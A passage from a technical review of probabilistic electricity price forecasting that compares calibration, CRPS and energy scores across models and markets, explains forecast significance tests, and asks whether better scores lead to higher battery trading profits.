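- A threshold-weighted CRPS with weight only between two fixed prices is always finite, and it ignores how far a price lies beyond them.
- The logarithmic score needs a density but no mean.

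Researchers who only want to compare two forecasts with finite means can also keep the ordinary CRPS, take the difference between the forecasts' scores each hour, and average those differences. At each possible price, the forecasts' squared gaps from the outcome's step function differ by at most twice the distance between their cumulative curves. The difference in score is therefore at most twice the area between the curves, however extreme the outcome is.

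### Recalibrating forecasts of negative prices

Negative electricity prices are more common than spikes, so the lower tail has more data than the upper one. In October 2026, Wessel and Allen tested a correction for the lower tail in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*.

The method divides the possible prices into ranges and recalibrates the forecast separately within each. Suppose a forecast gives a 4% probability to a negative price and 1% to a price below −€30, which puts −€30 at the 25% level within the negative range. If only 10% of the negative prices in past data fell at or below their forecast's 25% level, the method changes 25% to 10%. It then rescales the probabilities of the ranges so that, on average over the past data, they match how often prices fell into each range. Joining the pieces gives a continuous distribution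 for every hour.

Wessel and Allen applied this to hourly German day-ahead prices. Their base model, a neural network, predicts the four parameters of a Johnson's S_U distribution, which can be skewed and heavy-tailed, for each of the 24 hours. They tuned it on data from 2015 to 2017, retrained it every week on the preceding 1,456 days and evaluated its forecasts for 2019 and 2020. Each week they also refitted the recalibration on the model's forecasts from the previous 182 days. The ranges were negative prices and four equally common groups of non-negative prices.

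They compared the method with two alternatives: ordinary quantile recalibration, which uses one correction for all prices, and a method that aims for auto-calibration. The calibration error in the table is the sum of squared gaps that Kuleshov and colleagues use, here at ten levels, rather than the ECE. For negative prices, it measures only the severity. The last column is the forecast frequency of negative prices divided by the actual frequency.

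| Forecast | CRPS | Calibration error, all prices | Calibration error, negative prices | Frequency of negative prices, forecast/actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 2.65 | 0.0009 | 0.0611 | 0.94 |
| Quantile recalibration | 2.67 | 0.0008 | 0.0636 | 0.97 |
| Recalibration for auto-calibration | 2.78 | 0.0006 | 0.1290 | 1.14 |
| Separate recalibration by price range | 2.70 | 0.0004 | 0.0051 | 1.05 |
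| Separate, then quantile recalibration | 2.71 | 0.0010 | 0.0082 | 1.04 |

Every version is almost perfectly calibrated over all prices, but this hides a clear error below zero. The original forecasts overstated how far below zero negative prices would be. Ordinary recalibration left this error unchanged, and the method designed for auto-calibration doubled it. Recalibrating by range reduced the error from 0.0611 to 0.0051, or from a typical gap of eight percentage points per level to about two. It did not clearly improve the predicted frequency of negative prices, which went from 6% too low to 5% too high.

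An error of 0.0051 is about what a perfectly calibrated forecast would get by chance, since its expected error on this measure is 1.65/k after k independent negative prices. Prices were negative in about 3.4% of hours in 2020, or roughly 300 hours, which gives an expected error of 0.0055 for that year alone. Negative prices come in clusters, so the effective number of independent prices is smaller and the improvement is less certain than the hour count suggests.

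The CRPS worsened by 1.9%, from 2.65 to 2.70, and all the other recalibrations worsened it too. Wessel and Allen consider this tolerable in exchange for better calibration on important outcomes. The opening calculation helps explain why the CRPS did not improve, since correcting the shape of a distribution in about 2% of hours can improve it very little. The increase probably comes from noise in the corrections, which the method re-estimates each week from six months of data. Wessel and Allen recalibrated all five ranges at once, so the results do not show how much of the increase comes from the negative range. They also report one value per method, without error bars.

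The study does not test the method on spikes. Its test period ended before the energy crisis, and the highest of its five price ranges contains a quarter of all non-negative prices, so most prices in it are ordinary. A separate range above €300 would have contained an average of only about 20 hours per six months in 2025, too few for a reliable correction.

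## Comparing models on electricity prices

Few studies report the ECE, the CRPS and the energy score for the same forecasts of real prices. Lettner and colleagues report all three for four kinds of model, tested on 2024 prices in the German-Luxembourg market zone. Which model is best depends on the measure, and two models with almost the same ECE differ by 70% in CRPS.

### Four models and three ways of training them

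Every model forecasts the next day's 24 hourly prices from the previous 168 hours. The German training data run from October 2018 to the end of 2022, and Lettner and colleagues chose the models' settings using 2023 data.

NHITS with quantile regression is the two-stage model described earlier, in which a regression turns a neural network's point forecasts into quantiles. The normalizing flow, which also appeared earlier, is trained here on the energy score. It receives a summary of the past week from a Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models.

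Moirai and ChronosX are time-series foundation models. Moirai, from Salesforce, outputs a weighted mixture of four standard distributions, including a Student's t-distribution for extreme values. ChronosX adds extra inputs to Amazon's Chronos, which sorts past values into numbered bins and predicts the next bin as a language model predicts the next word. Sampling about a hundred price paths this way gives an ensemble. Moirai's pretraining data include no dedicated electricity price series, and Chronos's include one, from Spain.

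Lettner and colleagues first ran the two pretrained models on past prices without further training. They then fine-tuned them on the German data, adding calendar information such as the hour and the weekday, and trained the other two models from scratch on the same data. Finally, they trained all four on 14 neighbouring zones and adapted them with either no German data, one eight-day German sample or 30 days of German data.

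Each model comes in three sizes, called small, medium and large here. The table shows selected results from before training on neighbouring zones. Lower is better in every column.

| Model | Training | ECE | CRPS | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai, medium | None | 0.047 | 16.63 | 18.13 |
| ChronosX, large | None | 0.060 | 15.76 | 16.94 |
| Moirai, medium | Fine-tuned | 0.042 | 14.22 | 15.55 |
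| ChronosX, small | Fine-tuned | 0.076 | 13.86 | 14.93 |
| ChronosX, medium | Fine-tuned | 0.066 | 15.60 | 16.60 |
| ChronosX, large | Fine-tuned | 0.057 | 13.63 | 14.48 |
| NHITS with quantile regression, small | Default settings | 0.112 | 16.96 | 16.82 |
| NHITS with quantile regression, large | Default settings | 0.134 | 41.90 | 31.74 |
| Normalizing flow, large | Default settings | 0.132 | 24.65 | 24.23 |
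| NHITS with quantile regression, small | Tuned settings | 0.107 | 16.87 | not given |
| Normalizing flow, medium | Tuned settings | 0.125 | 24.23 | 24.00 |

The CRPS and the energy score rank the 12 models trained on German data with fixed settings (four families in three sizes) in the same order. This fits the earlier finding that the energy score mostly rewards accuracy in the individual hours.

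The two scores rank the models differently once the untrained models are included. The small NHITS model has a worse CRPS than the medium Moirai and all three versions of ChronosX without training, but a better energy score than any untrained model. Differences in the dependence between hours could cause this, as could a few large errors within a day, which the energy score weights more heavily.

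The printed energy scores are not on the standard scale. For 24 prices, the standard score is usually five to six times the CRPS, as in the German forecasts by Hirsch and Ziel, but here the two are close. Lettner and colleagues print the formula without any scaling, but when training the flow they average the CRPS over random weighted sums of the 24 prices, which gives values of about this size. Dividing the standard score by √24 would do so too. The scores can rank the models in this benchmark, but readers need to know the scale to compare them with another paper's scores.

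### The best ECE and the best CRPS

After fine-tuning, the medium Moirai has the best ECE, and the large ChronosX has the best CRPS and energy score. Moirai's CRPS is 4% worse than ChronosX's, and its energy score is 7% worse.

Moirai is better calibrated than ChronosX but has a worse CRPS, and a rough calculation shows why. If the forecasts were normal distributions and only their widths were wrong, Moirai's ECE of 0.042 would worsen its CRPS by 1.5%, and ChronosX's ECE of 0.057 would worsen its CRPS by 2.8%. Better calibration therefore improves Moirai's CRPS by only about 1%. ChronosX more than makes up for this with better discrimination, meaning its forecasts follow day-to-day price changes more closely.

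ChronosX's lead is larger on the energy score than on the CRPS. ChronosX draws each hour's price given the prices it has already drawn, so its paths can reproduce the dependence between hours, whereas Moirai computes its distributions in a single pass. This may explain the difference, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm it.

The gap in the ECE, 0.015, is one or two standard errors. If a model's forecasts are consistently too high or too low, the ECE is the distance between the average PIT value and 0.5, and over 366 independent days that average has a standard error of 0.289/√366 = 0.015. If only the width is wrong, the standard error of the ECE is about half as large. Some of the noise cancels because both models face the same days, but the data still don't show which of the two is better calibrated. They do show that both are better calibrated than the tuned flow, whose ECE is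 0.125.

### The same ECE with very different errors

With default settings, the large flow and the large NHITS model have similar ECEs (0.132 and 0.134) but different CRPS values (24.65 and 41.90). The ECE treats a price €1 below a quantile the same as one €100 below it, while the CRPS takes the distance into account.

The CRPS and the ECE also rank the three sizes of the default NHITS model differently. From small to large, the CRPS rises from 16.96 to 27.99 to 41.90, while the ECE goes from 0.112 to 0.143 to 0.134. Lettner and colleagues suspect that the larger sets of point forecasts, up to 512 per day, interacted badly with the regression's default learning rate, but they did not isolate the cause. After tuning, the three sizes have a CRPS between 16.57 and 17.07.

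A small part of the ECE may come from linear interpolation between the fitted quantiles in the default NHITS models, which fit no level between 10% and 50% or between 50% and 90%. If prices were normally distributed and every fitted quantile were exactly right, the interpolation alone would give an ECE of about 0.02, averaged over all levels, but would hardly change the CRPS.

### Training on neighbouring zones

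The ranking changes again when the models learn from other zones. The next table shows the results after adaptation to 30 days of German prices from late 2023.

| Model | ECE | CRPS | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHITS with quantile regression, small | 0.062 | 13.60 | not given |
| ChronosX, small | 0.079 | 13.64 | 14.78 |
| Normalizing flow, medium | 0.083 | 19.97 | 19.48 |
| Moirai, medium | 0.132 | 16.59 | 17.39 |

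NHITS, with about 115,000 parameters, now has the best ECE and practically the same CRPS as ChronosX, which has 46 million. Compared with the tuned version trained only on German data, NHITS's CRPS fell by almost a fifth and its ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.062. By the same rough calculation as above, better calibration accounts for less than a third of the CRPS improvement. Most of it comes from more accurate forecasts, probably because the 14 further zones supply far more training data. The neighbouring data also run to the end of 2023, a year past the end of the German training data, so the models learned from a more recent market.

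NHITS has a good ECE because its second stage fits quantiles to outcomes from data that the neural network did not train on, which corrects the network's errors in level and width. Lettner and colleagues therefore read the result as evidence for this kind of correction, not for the network itself. NHITS leads ChronosX by 0.017, again one or two standard errors. It also led by 0.012 to 0.016 with less German data, but this does not independently confirm the lead, because all the comparisons use the same 366 test days.

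The measures diverge most for Moirai. Without any training, the medium version has an ECE of 0.047 and a CRPS of 16.63. After training on the neighbouring zones, but not on any German data, its CRPS improves slightly to 16.49 and its energy score improves from 18.13 to 17.21, but its ECE almost triples to 0.136. This increase is far larger than the sampling noise. Moirai is clearly overconfident in the one hour of the day for which Lettner and colleagues print PIT histograms.

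If Moirai's only fault were that its distributions are too narrow, an ECE of 0.136 would worsen its CRPS by 14%. Correcting the widths would then lower its score from 16.49 to about 14.5, but would lower the untrained model's score only from 16.63 to 16.3. Training on the neighbouring zones thus probably improved Moirai's forecasts considerably but also made them too confident, and the two effects nearly cancel in the CRPS. The trained version is the better choice if the forecasts can be recalibrated, though the untrained one might be preferable if they can't.

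### One run, one zone and one year

Every number in the benchmark comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be luck. Lettner and colleagues don't name a winner when two models' CRPS values differ by less than about 0.5, but that margin may be too small. After fine-tuning, the medium ChronosX scores 15.60, much worse than the small (13.86) and large (13.63) versions, although the three were within 0.5 of one another before fine-tuning. If an unlucky run caused this, chance can shift the CRPS by almost 2, three times the gap between the fine-tuned Moirai and ChronosX.

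Lettner and colleagues evaluated the forecasts only in Germany and Luxembourg and ran no significance tests on the 2024 scores. They also give no energy score for the tuned NHITS model or for the version trained on neighbouring zones. This omission matters because NHITS with quantile regression produces a separate set of quantiles for each hour. Its energy score would depend on an additional rule for combining the hours into paths, which the CRPS does not evaluate.

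A simple baseline, which uses the prices at the same hour on the last 28 days as an ensemble, has a CRPS of 19.90. This is lower than the CRPS of every flow in the study, including the one trained on 15 zones, which scored 19.97. The baseline updates daily with new prices, whereas the flows learned mostly from the crisis years and stayed fixed during 2024. Shifts in the price level are a likely reason for the flows' poor scores, since that flow's CRPS improved from 22.92 to 19.97 after it learned from 30 recent days of German prices.

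Lettner and colleagues did not test the two reference models that are common in research on electricity prices, a neural network and a regression with many lagged prices. Their main comparison also left out forecasts of the next day's wind and solar output, which practical forecasters rely on.

Another risk with pretrained models is that their pretraining data may overlap with the test period. Lipiecki and Weron, whose five-year comparison also covers battery profits, say they cannot fully rule this out for models pretrained on real series. Models pretrained only on synthetic data avoid this risk.

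### The Diebold–Mariano test

Two models' average scores always differ, and a few unusual days can decide which is lower. In 1995 Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the test that most forecasting studies now use to judge such differences. Let d_t be the first model's score on day t minus the second's. With T days and an average difference d̄, the statistic is

DM = d̄ / √(V/T).

V is the long-run variance of the differences. It takes into account that one model may do better for several days in a row, in which case the days contain less information than the same number of independent ones. The usual estimate, due to Newey and West, is

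V = γ₀ + 2 Σ (1 − j/(m + 1)) γ_j,

where γ₀ is the variance of d_t, γ_j is the covariance between differences j days apart, and the sum runs from j = 1 to m. If the two models have the same expected score, the statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution. A one-sided test at the 5% level therefore concludes that the second model is better if the statistic exceeds 1.64.

Suppose the second model's CRPS is €0.50 lower on average, the margin that Lettner and colleagues use. This adds up to €12 over the 24 hours of a day. If the daily difference has a standard deviation of €120 and the days are independent, the standard error over 365 days is €6.28 and the statistic is 1.91, which is significant. If the differences on consecutive days instead have a correlation of 0.3, which is multiplied by 0.3 for each further day, the estimate with m = 4 raises the standard error to €7.98.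 The statistic falls to 1.50, which is not significant.

When models forecast whole days, the hourly score differences within a day are dependent. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, a test that treats the hours as independent understates the standard error by a factor of √(1 + 23 × 0.5) = 3.5, and a model with no real advantage will often look significantly better. The usual solution is to add up the 24 hourly CRPS values and test the daily totals. Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, do this for the British market, with m = 10 for a year of days. The energy score already gives one value per day. A daily total gives the most weight to the hours with the largest errors, usually the evening, so some researchers also run a separate test for each hour.

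The test assumes that the differences behave the same way throughout the test period, which is doubtful for electricity prices. In the German data discussed below, average CRPS values were about seven times as high in 2022 as in 2020, so a test over all five years would mostly reflect the energy crisis. *Online Multivariate Regularized Distributional Regression for High-dimensional Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* (Hirsch, 2025) first uses the augmented Dickey–Fuller test to check whether the differences drift like a random walk. Passing that test does not mean that the variance is constant, so splitting the test period into years is a useful additional check.

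Hirsch forecasts all 24 German prices jointly and runs the Diebold–Mariano test separately for each score, over 1,831 days. His models let the dependence between hours change with conditions such as renewable output. They did well on the logarithmic, variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores and had mixed results on the other measures. He also checks prediction bands that should contain the whole day's prices with a stated probability. Separate 90% intervals for each hour are not enough, because if the hours were independent, all 24 prices would fall inside their intervals on only 8% of days.

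A significant result in one period may not carry over to the next. Lettner and colleagues used the test on data from 2023 to decide which extra inputs to give each model. For Moirai, three groups of inputs passed: carbon prices with electricity demand, gas prices with an estimated power price, and the generation mix. In 2024 each group made Moirai's forecasts much worse, raising the CRPS from 14.22 to between 18.39 and 18.97. The test measures only whether a difference on the days tested could be chance, not whether the model will respond to the same inputs in the same way a year later.

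### Conditional predictive ability

Two models can have the same average score even if one is better in volatile weeks and the other in calm ones. Such weeks come in runs, so a forecaster could often tell in advance which model to use. The Diebold–Mariano test does not detect this difference because it tests only whether the average scores differ.

Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White proposed a test for such cases in 2006. Its null hypothesis is that nobody can predict from information available beforehand which model will score better. The usual version for electricity prices takes yesterday's difference as that information. For each day, it forms the vector

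Z_t = (d_t, d_t × d_{t−1}),

whose two entries both have an expected value of zero under the null hypothesis. The first entry picks up a difference in the average score, and the second picks up an advantage that persists from one day to the next. With Z̄ the average of these vectors and Ω the average of the products Z_t Z_tᵀ, the statistic is

T × Z̄ᵀ Ω⁻¹ Z̄.

At the 5% level, the test rejects the null hypothesis if the statistic exceeds 5.99. For one-day-ahead forecasts, the null hypothesis implies that the differences are uncorrelated over time, so no Newey–West correction is needed. A rejection does not by itself show which model is better, so researchers usually choose the one with the lower average score.

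### Quantile averaging on German prices

*Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts* (Lipiecki and Uniejewski, 2025) uses this test to compare seven ways of turning point forecasts into predictive distributions. All seven start from the same 25 point forecasts for each German price from 2020 to 2024, so any difference in their scores is due to how they convert those forecasts into distributions. The 25 forecasts come from small neural networks that differ only in the randomness of their training.

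Historical simulation adds the errors of the past 364 days to the forecast. Conformal prediction does the same but assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. Quantile regression averaging fits each of 99 percentiles as a weighted sum of the 25 forecasts, which means estimating 26 numbers per percentile from 364 days. This invites overfitting, and there are three remedies:

- averaging the 25 forecasts first,
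- the lasso, which penalises large weights,
- the isotonic version proposed in the paper, which forbids negative weights, so that a higher point forecast can never lower a quantile.

Isotonic distributional regression, the method that Arnold and colleagues use to decompose the CRPS, fits the whole distribution directly.

Lipiecki and Uniejewski state in a footnote that they leave out the factor of two in the CRPS, so the table shows twice their CRPS values. Its second column is the average pinball loss at the 1% and 99% levels over all five years. This loss is not doubled.

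| Method | Loss at the 1% and 99% levels | CRPS 2022 | CRPS 2023 | CRPS 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 1.002 | 22.54 | 11.46 | 15.52 |
| Conformal prediction | 0.995 | 22.63 | 11.39 | 15.55 |
| Isotonic distributional regression | 1.180 | 22.86 | 10.05 | 15.56 |
| Quantile regression averaging | 1.088 | 23.53 | 10.79 | 15.56 |
| Quantile regression on the average forecast | 0.855 | 22.03 | 10.53 | 15.21 |
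| Lasso version | 0.788 | 22.01 | 10.21 | 14.98 |
| Isotonic version | 0.781 | 22.03 | 10.27 | 14.96 |

Isotonic distributional regression had poor coverage at all four interval levels that Lipiecki and Uniejewski checked, from 80% to 98%, and the worst loss in the tails, but it had the best CRPS of all seven methods in 2023. With 364 days of past data, its 1% and 99% quantiles are unreliable because they depend on only three or four observations each. These levels contribute so little to the CRPS that an otherwise good distribution can still have the best score.

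Conformal prediction shows the opposite pattern, with good coverage at the 96% and 98% levels but a CRPS in 2023 that was 11% worse than that of the isotonic version. Its intervals have the same width on calm and volatile days. Fixed-width intervals can still contain the right share of prices over a year, just as a climatological forecast can have a perfect ECE. The misses also fall mostly on one side of the interval, which coverage alone would not reveal. Lipiecki and Uniejewski detect this by comparing the share of prices above the interval with the share below it.

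Whether a difference is significant in the test of conditional predictive ability depends on how steady or predictable it is, as well as on its size. The isotonic version beat the lasso version by 0.13% in 2024, and the difference is significant at the 1% level. Isotonic distributional regression beat the isotonic version by 2.2% in 2023, but that difference is not significant. An improvement of 0.13% is too small to justify choosing a model on its own, but the isotonic version also took about 20 seconds to compute a day's forecasts, against ten minutes for the lasso.

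These results also offer a rough check on the benchmark by Lettner and colleagues, since both studies cover German prices in 2024. With the factor of two, the printed value of 7.48 for the isotonic version becomes 14.96. This is close to the fine-tuned foundation models and better than any NHITS model trained on German data with calendar information alone. Without the factor, the isotonic version would look far better than ChronosX, which scores 13.63. The comparison is only approximate, because Lipiecki and Uniejewski had forecasts of demand and renewable output and refitted their models every day, but deliberately used simple networks with five hidden units.

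### Price paths on the intraday market

After the day-ahead auction, traders buy and sell electricity on the intraday market until shortly before delivery. In *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning*, Chen, Lerch and colleagues (2025) forecast how the German price of each delivery hour moves during this trading. Each forecast is a joint distribution of ten average prices, one for each 15 minutes of trading from three hours to 30 minutes before delivery. The test covers 200 days in 2019.

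The generative model is a neural network that turns random noise into price paths and is trained on the energy score. It has two competitors. The lasso bootstrap makes a point forecast of the path and adds the complete error paths from the past 240 days. The other competitor combines quantile regression for each quarter-hour with a separate model of the dependence, estimated from past PIT values. The table shows the scores for the hours from 8 am to 7 pm.

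| Forecast | Energy score | Dawid–Sebastiani score | Variogram score, p = 1 | Variogram score, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso bootstrap | 10.18 | 38.43 | 34.06 | 0.70 |
| Quantile regression with separate dependence | 10.86 | 45.10 | 41.23 | 0.83 |
| Generative model | 10.30 | 34.76 | 33.46 | 0.70 |

The lasso bootstrap has the best energy score, but it beats the generative model by only 1%, even though the generative model was trained on that score. The generative model is 3.7 points better on the Dawid–Sebastiani score. If the forecasts were normal distributions, this would mean that it gives a typical path about six times the probability density. In the remaining hours, the bootstrap is also better on both variogram scores. Chen and colleagues call most of the differences between these two methods minor.

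Much of the pattern is probably due to how the two methods set the width of their forecasts. The bootstrap uses the errors of the past 240 days whether the market is calm or volatile, while the generative model adjusts its noise to the price variation of the past week. The Dawid–Sebastiani score squares each miss relative to the forecast's variance, so it penalizes a narrow forecast on a volatile day heavily. The bootstrap had by far the worst values of this score in the periods with the largest errors. The energy score grows only in proportion to the miss, and there the bootstrap benefits from its better point forecasts.

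Yu and Bunn (2026), in *OrderFusion+*, tested 13 models on quarter-hourly products from 2024 in the same market. Their own model learns from individual buy and sell orders for the delivery period it forecasts and neighbouring ones. They score the 10%, 50% and 90% quantile forecasts with the average pinball loss. Their coverage error is the ECE at these three levels, written as a percentage.

| Model | Average pinball loss | Coverage error | Mean absolute error |
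|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 30-minute price | 12.07 | 0.33% | 30.71 |
| Previous day's path | 21.95 | 0.70% | 56.91 |
| Transformer | 11.72 | 2.96% | 30.33 |
| TabPFN-TS (pretrained) | 12.05 | 8.62% | 28.63 |
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 19.05 | 4.28% | 31.17 |
| OrderFusion+ | 10.62 | 2.29% | 28.04 |

The first two rows are simple rules that repeat a recent price and set their quantiles from their own errors over the past seven days. Their coverage is therefore right on average, even when the forecasts are poor. Repeating the previous day's path gives the highest pinball loss of all 13 models but a lower coverage error than any trained or pretrained model. OrderFusion+ has the lowest pinball loss, and its improvement over every other model is significant in a one-sided Diebold–Mariano test.

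TabPFN-TS has the second-best mean absolute error and by far the worst coverage. Its pinball loss is about the same as that of the rule that repeats the latest 30-minute price, with no significant advantage in the test. For Chronos-2, a score over quantiles adds information to the point forecast's error. If the mean absolute error refers to the median, the median's pinball loss is half of it, and the loss at the two outer quantiles follows by subtraction. That loss averages 20.8 for Chronos-2 and 10.4 for the rule, although their medians are similar.

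The significance tests need some caution. With 13 models there are 156 one-sided comparisons, and if all models were equally good, about eight would still look significant at the 5% level. Consecutive quarter-hourly products also have overlapping three-hour forecast periods, so the roughly 35,000 deliveries in a year are far from independent.

A brief search found no studies of financial or other commodity prices that report at least two of the ECE, the CRPS and the energy score, though some may exist. Alexander and colleagues used exchange rates, interest rates and commodity indices, but compared multivariate scores on outcomes simulated from fitted models.

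### Coverage of spikes in Great Britain

Agrawal and O'Sullivan compared models of British day-ahead prices over all of 2025. The CRPS values of an LSTM, a neural network that reads prices in sequence, and a quantile regression forest differed by only 4.4%, and the difference was not significant in a Diebold–Mariano test. The forest averages many decision trees and takes its quantiles from weighted prices in its training data.

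When the price was above £200 per MWh, it fell within the forest's 90% interval in 71% of hours and within the network's in 12%. A regression benchmark had 89.3% coverage over all hours, close to the 90% target, but only 6% above £200. Agrawal and O'Sullivan then applied conformal prediction to the network's intervals. This corrected the overall coverage, but it shifted the bounds by the same amount in every hour and raised coverage above £200 to only 19%. Combining the forecasts of all three models by quantile regression averaging raised it to 65% without widening the intervals, and gave the lowest CRPS, £5.14.

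The CRPS in this study could not reveal much about spikes, because it uses only 11 quantile levels, from 5% to 95%.

The coverage above £200 is subject to the forecaster's dilemma, because it is computed on hours chosen by their outcome. In 2025, 52 of the 8,759 hours had such a price. A perfectly calibrated 90% interval should have about 438 prices above its upper end in a year, and all 52 spikes could be among them, so low coverage in these hours is compatible with perfect calibration. Agrawal and O'Sullivan fixed the £200 threshold before looking at the test data, which prevents them from choosing a convenient one, but the hours are still selected by their outcome.

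The unchanged width of the combined intervals is better evidence, because it shows the combination did not just raise its upper quantiles everywhere. A better check would select hours by what forecasters knew before the auction. In the 2023 and 2024 data, 40% of prices were above £150 in the hours when forecast demand exceeded forecast wind and solar output by at least 30 gigawatts. Coverage in such hours would show whether a model's intervals widen when spikes are likely.

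## Whether a better score means a more profitable forecast

In 1993 the meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished a forecast's quality, which scores such as the CRPS measure, from its value, the benefit to people who make decisions with it. Researchers on electricity prices usually measure value by simulating a battery that buys power when prices are low and sells it when they are high. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022) points out that no standard economic test exists. The rules of the battery simulation differ between studies.

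### The battery test

Lipiecki and Weron simulate a 1 MWh battery that loses 5% of the energy when it charges and another 5% when it discharges. Each cycle also costs €25 for wear and operation. Every day, the trader picks a buying hour and a later selling hour to maximise the predicted profit,

0.95 × selling price − buying price / 0.95 − 25,

using the median forecasts as prices. If the best predicted profit is negative, the trader does nothing.

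The rest of the distribution affects profit only through the limit prices. Suppose the forecast for 2 pm has a median of €40, a 75% quantile of €50 and a 95% quantile of €80, and the forecast for 7 pm has a median of €120, a 25% quantile of €105 and a 5% quantile of €75. The predicted profit is €46.9. A cautious trader sets limits from the central 50% intervals, paying at most €50 at 2 pm and accepting at least €105 at 7 pm. A bold trader uses the 90% intervals, paying up to €80 and accepting as little as €75. The two orders are linked, so either both go through or neither does.

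If the prices are €55 and €130, the bold trader earns €40.6 and the cautious one misses the trade, because €55 is above the limit. If they are €78 and €80, the bold trader loses €31.1 and the cautious one loses nothing. A third kind of trader trades at any price.

### Five years in three markets

Lipiecki and Weron ran this test on German, Polish and Spanish day-ahead prices from 2021 to 2025. They compared two models designed for electricity prices with nine variants of five pretrained model families, which they used without further training. The most accurate family was TabPFN, which was trained only on synthetic data tables and takes a market's past prices and other inputs as another table. The better of the two specialised models was a neural network, retrained every day, that predicts the parameters of a Johnson's S_U distribution for each hour.

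The table shows selected German results. Profits are five-year totals in euros, and the percentages are the intervals that set the limits.

| Model | CRPS | No limits | 90% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 9.15 | 131,919 | 121,026 | 99,013 | 90,787 | 80,768 |
| TabPFN-TS-3 | 9.33 | 132,716 | 125,903 | 105,989 | 94,907 | 85,416 |
| Specialised neural network | 10.70 | 130,434 | 122,825 | 104,520 | 95,842 | 86,123 |
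| Chronos-2 | 11.80 | 129,689 | 122,257 | 103,184 | 93,867 | 85,528 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 14.26 | 124,305 | 98,639 | 77,542 | 77,542 | 56,884 |
| Perfect foresight | 0 | 143,474 | | | | |

TabPFN-3's CRPS is 14.5% better than the network's, and the difference is significant at the 1% level in all three markets. Without limits, TabPFN-3 earns only 1.1% more profit than the network. With limits, the network earns more than TabPFN-3 at every setting, and 6.6% more at the most cautious one. Chronos-2 also earns more than TabPFN-3 at every setting with limits, although its CRPS is 29% worse.

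TabPFN-TS-3, which adds time-series features to the same kind of model, earns more than the network at the bolder settings and less at 60% and 50%. The pattern is the same in Poland. In Spain, the network leads at every setting from 80% down, and at 50% it earns €46,714, 18% more than TabPFN-3's €39,610.

TimesFM-2.5, which outputs only deciles, earns exactly the same at 70% and 60%, and the same at 90% and 80%, probably because the trader had to use the same limits for both settings in each pair. Part of its low profit therefore comes from its coarse output.

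Lipiecki and Weron tested whether the differences in accuracy were significant, but not the differences in profit. The network's lead over TabPFN-3 at the cautious German setting is €5,355, or €2.93 a day. If the days are independent, this lead would be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level only if the daily difference in profit had a standard deviation below about €76.

Every model in every market earned the most without trading limits. The limits prevented some large losses and generally raised the profit per trade, but they also blocked many profitable trades. At the cautious settings, a model's total profit therefore depends heavily on how often its limits allow a trade.

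Nitka and Weron (2023) found a similar conflict in an earlier German study, *Combining predictive distributions of electricity prices*. They combined several models' forecasts over 554 days in 2019 and 2020, using either equal weights or weights chosen to minimise the CRPS. One combination with optimised weights was significantly more accurate than all its competitors. It earned 2.3% less than the same models with equal weights when the limits came from 50% intervals, but 4.8% more with 90% intervals. They suggest that equal weights did better at the lowest percentiles, which helped when prices fell early in the Covid-19 pandemic.

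### A battery needs the order of the hours

Without limits, a battery's profit depends on the forecast only through the hours that the trader chooses. A forecast that is €50 too high in every hour would have a terrible CRPS, but it leads to the same hours as a perfect one, because the error doesn't change the price difference between any two hours. The trader may skip a few barely profitable days, since the battery's losses make the predicted profit about €5 too low. *When Forecast Accuracy Fails* (2026) makes the general point that two forecasts have the same value for the decision if they lead to the same charging schedule.

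*Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets* (Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski, 2025) gives an example of two forecasts with the same mean absolute error (€9) and root mean squared error (€10). One follows the shape of the day's prices and earns €24.68, while the other earns €0.16.

They then produced 192 point forecasts of German prices for 2020 to 2024 and correlated each measure of accuracy with profit across the forecasts. For a battery that charges in one hour, the rank correlation between profit and mean absolute error was only −0.17. The correlation with how well a forecast ordered the hours of the day was 0.80. The strongest correlation, −0.96, was with how far prices in the hours that the forecast picked as cheapest and most expensive were from the day's actual lowest and highest prices. A strong correlation is expected there, because that measure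 is almost the same as the lost profit. For a battery that needs three hours to charge, the correlation between profit and mean absolute error was stronger, at −0.37.

*Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets* (2026) found that larger forecast errors went with lower profits. The analysis compares daily errors with daily profits, so it shows that a trader earns less on days that are hard to forecast. It doesn't show whether a more accurate model earns more than a less accurate one.

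### How a wrong forecast can earn more

Hirsch and Ziel prove that the profit from trading with quantile limits is not a proper score. Let the trader buy in hour b and sell in hour s, with a buying limit at the 1 − τ quantile and a selling limit at the τ quantile. The 50% setting corresponds to τ = 0.25 and the 90% setting to τ = 0.05. Trades that don't go through earn nothing, so

expected profit = P(both orders go through) × average profit of the trades that go through.

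If a forecaster knows the true distributions but states twice their standard deviation, both limits become looser and more trades go through. The additional trades have a higher buying price or a lower selling price than the others, so the average profit per trade falls. Hirsch and Ziel show that either effect can be larger, so total profit can rise or fall.

One of their simulated cases has independent, normally distributed prices with a standard deviation of €10 and means of €50 in the buying hour and €100 in the selling hour. For a battery without losses or costs, we can calculate the expected profit exactly. At the 50% setting, the honest forecaster's orders go through with probability 0.75² = 56% and earn an average of €58.5 when they do, so the expected profit is €32.9 a day. If the forecast doubles the standard deviation to €20, 83% go through and earn an average of €53.5, so the expected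 profit is €44.5 a day. The wrong forecast earns 35% more, although its CRPS is 16% worse in both hours.

Widening a forecast adds trades and removes none, so it raises expected profit whenever the added trades are profitable on average. The next table adds a second case from their simulations, with a small price difference and a standard deviation of €20.

| Mean prices (buy, sell) | Setting | Half the true standard deviation | True distribution | Twice the true standard deviation |
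|---|---|---|---|---|
| €50, €100 | 50% | 24.7 | 32.9 | 44.5 |
| €50, €100 | 90% | 36.1 | 47.1 | 50.0 |
| €90, €100 | 50% | 13.5 | 15.2 | 14.2 |
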